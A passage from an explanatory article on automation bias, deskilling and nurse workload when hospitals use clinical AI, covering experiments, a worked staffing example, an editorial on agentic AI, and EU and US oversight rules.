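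| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group of radiologists misread most of the mammograms that the AI had labelled wrongly. The AI's error rate of 30% was far higher than radiologists would meet in practice, and no patient depended on their answers. The experiment therefore shows that AI can mislead experts, but not how often it does so at work.

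In real screening, AI's benefits can outweigh the mistakes radiologists make when they follow its wrong suggestions. Radiologists using AI in the MASAI trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system, even though some of them may have made such mistakes.

In another experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice but attributed it either to AI or to a human expert. The doctors' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Automation bias may therefore be partly a general tendency to defer to advice when unsure, which a hospital would not remove by replacing the software with a senior colleague.

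### When the AI misses something

In most of these experiments, the AI gave wrong advice. On a ward, the software may more often fail to give a warning when it should. The nearest test of this again comes from breast screening, where ten NHS mammogram readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

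The study had only ten readers, and the researchers deliberately included an unusually high number of AI errors. It also involved missing marks on images, which are not quite the same as missing alarms on a ward. Still, the result supports the fear that staff look less carefully when they think software is monitoring too. Lawyers for bereaved families have raised this fear about bedroom cameras.

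### What time pressure does

A nurse on a busy ward has little time to question a risk score. If time pressure makes people more likely to accept wrong advice, AI will be least safe where employers most want to use it to cover for missing staff.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested this with 28 pathology experts, who estimated what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. The experts worked first on their own, then at least two weeks later with an AI estimate beside each image. Each time, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for one kind of DNA test.

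In 38 of 560 decisions with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right without it switched to a wrong answer that matched the AI's. An earlier review had found rates of 6% to 11% in other medical fields. The 7% rate is far less alarming than the mammography results, partly because the AI here was real and often right. The experts were generally reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their first estimate. On average, their estimates were closer to the truth with AI than without it, whether or not they faced a countdown.

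The 7% is a share of all decisions, including those in which the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. The AI could mislead experts only when they had been right and it was wrong. If, for example, that was true of a quarter of the decisions, the experts switched to a wrong answer in about 27% of those cases. In another 29 decisions, the AI led an expert to correct a wrong answer. So although AI made the estimates more accurate on average, it moved slightly more of them to the wrong side of the 25% line than to the right side.

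Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. People often give different answers when they make an estimate from the same image twice, and nobody repeated the task without AI to measure how often this happened.

The experts made 19 of these switches in 280 decisions with the countdown and 19 in 280 without it. But the errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points from the truth instead of 19.4. The experts also relied more on the AI under pressure, moving about 54% of the way from their own estimate towards the AI's, compared with about 48% without the countdown.

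That small change could sometimes alter a decision. Suppose an expert thinks 40% of the cells are tumour cells and the AI estimates 10%. Moving 48% of the way towards the AI's estimate gives 25.6%, just above the line for the DNA test, while moving 54% of the way gives 23.8%, just below it. A nurse who adjusted her judgement of a patient's risk in the same way might end up just below the level at which she would call a doctor.

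With only 19 switches in each group, though, neither result is firm. A rough calculation, treating every decision as independent, gives a 95% confidence interval for time pressure's effect on frequency of about 4 percentage points lower to 4 points higher. The experiment might well have missed a rise from 7% to 11%. For the size of the errors, the same calculation gives a range from about 4 points smaller to 21 points larger, so the apparent increase in severity could be due to chance. The evidence that people rely more on AI under pressure is stronger because it draws on nearly all the decisions.

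The countdown was also a poor imitation of the pressure on a ward, which comes from other patients, interruptions and tiredness. Over half of the experts had more than 15 years' experience, and more experienced people relied less on the AI. Newly qualified nurses on a busy shift might do worse, but the experiment can't show by how much.

The effort needed to disagree with the AI may matter as much as the time available. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra work. Hospitals have some control over that effort. If a nurse can accept a suggested risk level with one click but must write an explanation to change it, more wrong suggestions will probably go uncorrected.

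### Ignoring good advice

Clinicians also reject correct advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. Median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that did not fit their first impression, but the trial did not test these explanations. Medical Economics reports on a review of 52 studies, which found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone.

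Nurses vary in how much they trust AI alerts. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* surveyed 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital and classed 27% as trusting AI too much, 41% as balanced and 32% as resistant. Nurses who were tired of alerts were more likely to say they would override them, but the survey measured their intentions at one time, not what they did at work. If nurses act on these intentions, frequent false alarms could lead some to ignore correct ones, while others still trust the system too much.

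A remedy for automation bias can therefore do harm if it makes people distrust AI in general. In the pathology experiment, a rule against changing one's mind would have prevented all 38 harmful switches but also the 29 helpful ones.

### Explanations and warnings

Many developers try to help users spot errors by showing the reasons for a prediction, but this had little effect at Ohio State. Explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust wrong recommendations more, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education. One reason is that many explanations are approximations produced by a second method after the prediction. They can sound convincing without showing how the model reached its answer.

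A cheaper remedy is to warn people that the AI makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people classified tissue samples with help from a biased AI, and concludes that warnings led them to adopt less of its bias. But the researchers invented the diseases, the samples and the AI, so participants couldn't use medical knowledge to check the AI's answers. Experienced nurses might benefit more from a warning because they have such knowledge, or less if they have seen the same warning every day for a year.

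### AI that withholds doubtful predictions

A more ambitious approach is for the AI to withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong and leave those decisions to the clinician. Developers often test this by assuming that clinicians will then decide as they would have without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) found that this assumption was partly wrong.

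Researchers gave 259 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients who were struggling to breathe. Such patients may have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these, and each needs a different treatment. Every clinician worked through three cases without AI and then six with it. A randomly chosen group saw all the AI's predictions. For the others, the software withheld wrong predictions and showed a message saying "the model defers to you" instead.

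The results below cover only the decisions for which the AI's prediction was wrong, plus a few correct predictions that the researchers withheld to make the test more realistic:

| | Clinician alone | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians did not give | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

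Withholding predictions recovered part of the lost accuracy. Unneeded treatment returned to about the level without AI, but clinicians missed needed treatment as often as when they saw wrong predictions. They missed 11 more of every 100 needed treatments than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues consider missed treatment potentially more harmful than unneeded treatment for these patients, so the improvement in overall accuracy could be misleading.

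The clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had to confirm before starting that they understood it did not mean this. They may also have focused on the conditions for which the AI still showed a prediction. On a ward, a nurse could similarly take a blank early-warning score to mean low risk when the system had left it blank for lack of recent measurements.

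A real system would probably do worse than the experimental one, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. Software on a ward would have to estimate its own uncertainty, so it would show some wrong predictions and withhold more correct ones. Every clinician also did the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain part of the decline in the later cases.

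Wrong predictions reduced accuracy by 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and by 10 among doctors. Withholding those predictions recovered 13 points for nurse practitioners and physician assistants but only 2 for doctors. Both groups still missed more treatments than they did without the AI. Clinicians who had already used decision-support tools at work missed only slightly more, which suggests that practice may help. But these clinicians were also older and more likely to be doctors, and the study was too small to compare such groups reliably.

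Since remedies can have unexpected effects, Morey and colleagues recommend testing nurses and AI together before a hospital installs a system. The tests should include cases in which the AI does well, poorly and very badly, and report the results for each separately. Joint testing is slower and more expensive than testing the software alone, and the researchers have an interest in promoting a method they developed. But testing the software alone would not have shown that participants at Ohio State did worse on easy cases, or that clinicians missed more treatments when the AI withheld a prediction than when they had no AI.

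### Whether clinicians lose skills

AI might also make clinicians worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the video as the doctor works.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Sánchez reports that the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If the cause was loss of skill, the loss was fast and large enough to matter, because patients whose doctors find fewer adenomas are more likely to develop bowel cancer later.

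But the study was not randomised, and other things may have changed between the two periods. For example, if doctors tended to use the AI for patients at higher risk, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for some differences and still found a decline, but they could not adjust for differences they had not measured.

A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

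| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for changes in their patients, their rates before and after AI were nearly the same, although the unadjusted later rate of 36.3% was higher. Three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change in either direction.

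The two studies may not conflict. The doctors in Poland were still using AI on some days, while those in Norway had stopped altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. An earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was marking polyps, and this habit could carry over to the next colonoscopy without it. The difference between the studies could also be due to chance. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were between 24% lower and 12% higher than before. The Polish range for adenomas was 11% to 47% lower, so the two ranges overlap.

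If the Polish result reflects a habit of looking less, the wards most at risk are those where AI covers only some patients, such as mental health wards with cameras in some bedrooms and not in others. Nurses who move between wards with and without an early-warning system would face a similar risk. No study here measured whether nurses become worse at noticing that a patient is deteriorating, and *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that researchers had rarely examined loss of skill in any clinical job. Student nurses may be at greater risk than experienced ones, because they could come to depend on a risk score before learning to judge a patient without it.

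## Who checks the AI when the ward is short of nurses

Developers can make AI errors easier to spot, but someone still needs time to look for them. Ontario's AI scribes, Oxevision and the NHS's current AI triage all rely on staff to catch the software's mistakes, and health systems often adopt such tools because they have too few staff. Park and Newbold write that oversight "presupposes someone with the time and standing to exercise it". If so, having enough nurses on a shift is itself a safeguard against AI errors.

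### One nurse's shift with six to nine patients

Suppose a ward uses an AI scribe, an early-warning system and software that suggests tasks. In this invented example, each patient generates nine AI outputs in a twelve-hour shift, which take 12 minutes to check:

| AI output | Number per patient | Time to check each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft notes and handover summaries | 2 | 2 minutes | 4 |
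| Updated risk scores | 4 | 30 seconds | 2 |
| Suggested tasks or orders | 2 | 1 minute | 2 |
| Alerts that need a visit to the bedside | 1 | 4 minutes | 4 |

Each patient also needs 65 minutes of care that can't wait, such as medicines, washing and wound dressings. Breaks and handovers take 90 minutes however many patients the nurse has. Her 720 minutes then divide up as follows:

| Patients per nurse | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
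|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care that can't wait | 390 | 455 | 520 | 585 |
| Breaks and handovers | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Time left | 240 | 175 | 110 | 45 |
| Time needed to check the AI | 72 | 84 | 96 | 108 |
| Left after checking | 168 | 91 | 14 | −63 |

With six patients, the nurse can check everything and still have almost three hours to sit with a frightened patient, ring a surgeon for the second time, or notice that someone has left her tea. With eight patients she has almost none of that time left, and with nine she can't finish the checks.

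The nurse with nine patients has 81 outputs to check in 45 minutes. She can spend about 33 seconds on each, instead of the 80 seconds a proper check takes on average, or check 34 properly and leave 47. If she left 47 and 2% of outputs contained a serious error, an average of about one serious error would go unchecked per shift.

The table leaves out any time the AI saves. If it saved seven minutes per patient, a nurse with nine patients would just have time for the checks in her shift. But if a hospital moved from six patients per nurse without AI to nine with it, the AI would have to save about 34 minutes per patient to leave her the same 240 minutes, which is more than half the time taken by care that can't wait.

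Delays grow well before the nurse runs out of time. In a simple queueing model, where jobs arrive at random and she does them in order, the average wait for a job to start is:

average wait = average length of a job × share of time busy ÷ share of time free

If jobs average five minutes, the wait is about 16 minutes with six patients and 35 with seven. With eight patients, the nurse is busy 98% of the time, and the wait would eventually exceed four hours, though the shift would probably end before it got that long. With nine, the queue grows until the shift ends.

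A real nurse would answer alerts first. In the same model, an alert would then wait while she finished her current task, for about four minutes if she had six patients and about five if she had nine. Almost all the extra delay would fall on work without an alarm, such as routine vital signs and draft notes. A hospital that measured only how fast nurses answer alerts would therefore see little change. But late vital signs would leave an early-warning system with old data, so some alerts that should sound would not.

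### Evidence from short-staffed wards

Research on real wards supports part of this. Park and Newbold cite a study of general nursing care in which nurses left more care undone when their workload was higher. Nurses would probably skip checks on a risk score at least as readily as checks on a patient, but the study didn't cover checks on AI, so it doesn't show how many they would skip.

Alerts can also go unanswered for reasons other than staffing. At Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, clinicians left far fewer red alerts unresolved after coaching began. A hospital that added nurses but didn't train or encourage them to use the AI might still have many ignored alerts.

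Visits took longer with AI in Penda's first study but not in the later trial, so checking may take less time as clinicians get used to a tool. In the pathology experiment, experts moved further towards the AI's estimate when they had a ten-second countdown, which suggests that people rely more on AI when time is short. But none of these studies measured how quickly nurses respond to alarms as they take on more patients.

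None of these studies deliberately varied staffing and AI together. The trials of CONCERN and AI scribes compared care with and without the technology but didn't change staffing. Japan's demonstration homes changed staffing and technology at the same time, so it isn't clear how much of the result came from having fewer workers and how much from the sensors. A hospital therefore can't use these studies to determine whether AI that is safe with six patients per nurse is still safe with nine.

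A trial with four groups of wards could test whether the AI's benefit depends on staffing. Half the wards would get an extra nurse on each shift, and the AI would go to half of the wards with the extra nurse and half of those without. Adding nurses avoids the ethical objection to removing them. If the AI prevented ten late rescues per 1,000 patients on the better-staffed wards but only two on the others, its benefit would depend on having nurses to act on it, and a hospital that cut posts because of the AI would lose most of that benefit.

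### How far one error can spread

Park and Newbold's November 2026 editorial is about *agentic* AI, which they define as software that receives an objective, then chooses and carries out a series of actions without a person approving each one. Most clinical AI does not yet work this way. They worry that one error by such software could affect every patient it covers, not just the few assigned to one nurse.

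This matters even if the software is more reliable. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients and 25 nurses, and each nurse has a 1% chance per shift of making an error that affects all four of her patients. On average, one patient per shift is affected, and more than three nurses make such an error on the same shift only about once in 10,000 shifts. Now suppose software does the task instead, with a 0.5% chance per shift of an error that affects everyone. The average falls to half a patient per shift, but about once in 200 shifts all 100 patients are affected together, too many for an emergency team that can help only four.

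However, one error that affects everyone may be easier to notice than 25 different ones, and engineers can correct it for every patient at once. That would help most with errors that show quickly. But if software wrongly postponed checks on stable patients, staff might not see the harm for hours.

Park and Newbold present three propositions as hypotheses, and give results that would show each to be wrong:

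| Proposition | What would disprove it |
|---|---|
| When software acts without review at each step, errors may become linked across patients, which a ratio doesn't show. | Harmful events are as scattered across patients and shifts as on comparable wards without such software. |
| Automation may remove recorded tasks while weakening the unrecorded coordination between them. Workload then seems to fall as the ward gets worse at catching deterioration. | Measured workload falls, while missed care, failure to rescue and the speed of calling for help stay the same or improve. |
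| Because AI takes over easily recorded tasks first and hospitals buy it as technology, the same ratio may come to stand for different work. | Estimates of how staffing affects patients apply equally well to wards with much AI and wards with little. |

For the second, they cite a study of more than 1,600 runs of software in which several AI agents worked together. About 37% of failures came from poor coordination between agents, such as handovers that lost context. This supports their view that coordination is hard to automate, but only by analogy, since the study involved no nurses or patients.

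Researchers could start testing the third proposition now, because American hospitals already report which kinds of AI they use. But two hospitals may both report using predictive AI even if one uses it to assist nurses and the other uses it to justify having fewer of them. Researchers who compared only adoption could miss this difference, so they would also need to record which tasks nurses had stopped doing.

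The strongest objection, as Park and Newbold acknowledge, is that every earlier technology in health care created work for nurses. If AI does the same, nurses will have to supervise it, documentation will grow, and ratios will remain useful for another 20 years. They reply that agentic systems, unlike earlier technologies, do not need a person to operate them, so the past may be a poor guide, but they accept that this reasoning could be wrong.

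The objection that AI creates work seems right for the tools hospitals use now, because someone still has to check scribes and risk scores. Brad Goettl, the senior nurse at the American Nurses Enterprise, told Hagland that companies sometimes give nurses a new tool that doesn't solve their problem and may add to their burden. But if AI creates work, hospitals will need at least as many nurses as before, so the objection doesn't justify having fewer.

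A second objection is that AI could catch deterioration earlier than an overstretched nurse. The CONCERN trial is a good reason to take this seriously, but the system it tested relies on nurses' checks.

The editorial's practical advice doesn't depend on the hypotheses being right. It advises managers to keep a register that records each system's aim, who approved it and which tasks it takes over. They should time those tasks before the system is introduced, since nobody can reconstruct the figures later, and report missed care alongside workload. The editorial also advises them to treat oversight as work and provide staff for it.

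Park and Newbold also want software that stops and alerts a nurse when something goes wrong. They borrow this idea from Toyota, where one worker could safely tend many machines because the machines stopped themselves. On a ward, an early-warning system could withhold its score if the breathing rate was six hours old, and prompt a nurse to take a new one. The prompt would have to be clear, because clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment missed more treatments when the AI withheld a prediction. Each prompt would also take some of the nurse's time.

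### European and American rules on oversight

The European Union's AI Act classes AI-enabled medical devices as high-risk and requires high-risk systems to allow effective human oversight while in use. Organisations that use them must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A nurse with 33 seconds for each output could reasonably say that she lacks support, but the Act sets no minimum time or staffing level.

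These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. Park and Newbold write that rules for medical devices do not cover much of the software that is changing nurses' work, such as scheduling and documentation tools.

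The United States has no comprehensive federal law on medical AI. In the first seven months of 2026, 22 states enacted 33 laws on AI in health care, according to *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026). Few of them concern ward nursing. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) found that states had passed seven laws on AI in clinical care by mid-year, mostly about therapy and other mental health services. Texas, for example, requires licensed behaviour analysts to personally review all AI-generated treatment materials and record the review, but does not provide time for this extra work.

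#### Utah's definition of a real review

A Utah draft comes closest to requiring that clinicians have enough time to check AI outputs. The state's AI policy office posted it on 24 November 2026 for the 2027 legislative session. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft defines a "meaningful review" as one in which a licensed clinician evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient, with authority to change or reject it. A review doesn't count if it covers only a sample of outputs, if the output goes ahead unless the clinician stops it, or if the reviewer has too many outputs or too little time to judge each one.

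An AI system that diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review, as the draft defines it, could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, which includes regular audits. A hospital that gave its reviewers too many cases could therefore lose the right to use the system without such an agreement. But software that only drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis falls into a less restricted class as long as a clinician makes the decision, so the rule may do little for a nurse with 81 such outputs. The draft sets no number for "too many" or "too little", and legislators could still change or reject it.

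The draft would also give some legal protection to clinicians who act on wrong AI advice. The law would presume that they had met the standard of care if nothing in the system could reasonably have revealed the error. A patient's lawyer could overturn this presumption by showing that a reasonable clinician would have caught the error. It is unclear whether a jury would take a nurse's patient load into account when deciding what a reasonable nurse would have caught.

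#### California's protection for clinical judgement

California passed a broader but vaguer law in September 2026. AB 1979 requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed staff can exercise independent judgement when AI informs care, and bars AI from independently performing clinical functions reserved for licensed staff. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), exempts documentation that involves no professional judgement and does not mention staffing or time. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*.

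A nurse could argue that reasonable steps include giving her enough time to think, and a regulator might agree. But the hospital could point out that its software doesn't stop her from disagreeing with the AI. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) quotes the law's author, Mia Bonta, warning that a human in the loop is "not a panacea". She cited a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they used a systematically biased model. The law preserves clinicians' right to judge for themselves, but that would help them only if they recognised the bias.

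The California Nurses Association sponsored AB 1979, but a companion bill to protect staff who override AI, AB 2575, failed. AB 2575 would have declared that workers in direct patient care should be free to use their professional judgement, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. The California Hospital Association opposed it, objecting in its *Bill Tracker* that hospitals could not have taken action against a worker who overrode the AI, even if a patient was harmed.

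Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September because the state's labour commissioner would have had to decide questions of clinical standards beyond the office's expertise (Nonalgorithmic, *California kept clinical judgment in the law*, 2026). That is a fair objection to the choice of enforcer, and legislators could meet it by having the nursing and medical boards enforce the bill instead. Unions won seven of the nine AI bills they had backed, but Newsom vetoed two meant to protect health care workers (Johnson, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, 2026).

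#### The limits of a right to override

Fear of blame can affect a nurse's decision even where the law lets her disagree with the AI. Nonalgorithmic describes a Brown University study in which 652 adults from the general public read a written case about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. When the case involved no AI, 56.3% sided with the patient suing, compared with 72.9% when AI had flagged the bleed. The share fell to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. Although the case was about a radiologist, nurses may reasonably expect similar treatment. If so, they have a reason to follow up every alert, including those they think are false, which takes time from other patients.

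Other proposals deal with rights, titles or training rather than time. The federal Right to Override Act, introduced in October 2025, would require employers to allow timely overrides of AI and protect clinicians from retaliation. Congress.wiki's *Right to Override Act* (2025) lists no progress on the bill since then, and warns that courts could obtain records of overrides in malpractice cases. WSNA's *Sorry AI, you can't call yourself a nurse* (2026) explains that Washington State now reserves nursing titles for licensed people. This may stop chatbots from misleading patients, but it doesn't help nurses who have to check the chatbots' work.

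An Illinois bill described in Hamilton Consulting's *Absence of AI hospital rules worries nurses* proposed a better combination, capping the number of patients per registered nurse and letting nurses override AI when they judged that this was best for the patient. Nurses would have had both the authority to disagree and some protection for the time needed to do so. A newer Illinois bill would prohibit substituting AI for nursing services and keep AI advice under a nurse's control. Illinois General Assembly's *HB4804* (2026) lists no action after the bill went to the House Rules Committee in February.

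### What the American Nurses Association recommends

The American Nurses Association (ANA) published the findings of an expert group on AI in April 2026. *The pursuit of equity in nurse staffing and AI*, by Wells, McIntyre and Boston-Leary, lists the group's five priorities: guardrails led by nurses, a practical guide to using AI, better knowledge of AI among nurses, stronger advocacy on policy, and continued cooperation between sectors. The list does not mention hospitals providing time for checking AI. The guardrails and the practical guide could easily include it, and would be more useful if they did, because a nurse who has learned to recognise automation bias still needs a few minutes to act on that knowledge.

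Hospitals may adopt such guidance before legislators act. AONL's *Nursing leaders object to omission of nurses from administration's AI plan* (2026) reports that the White House's national AI framework does not discuss nursing, and that many hospitals are setting up their own rules. A hospital could begin by measuring how long nurses spend checking AI on an ordinary shift, then add that time to the staffing plan before deciding whether the AI had freed any staff. In the invented example, a ward with 36 patients would need 432 minutes of checking per shift, or 60% of one nurse's time.

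In 2023 the ANA backed federal legislation for minimum nurse-to-patient ratios, which would protect some of this time. California's existing ratios do the same in that state, although legislators wrote them without AI in mind. A cap of six patients would keep the nurse in the example from having nine, but it would not stop a hospital from adding more AI tools. If checking took 40 minutes per patient instead of 12, she would run out of time even with six.
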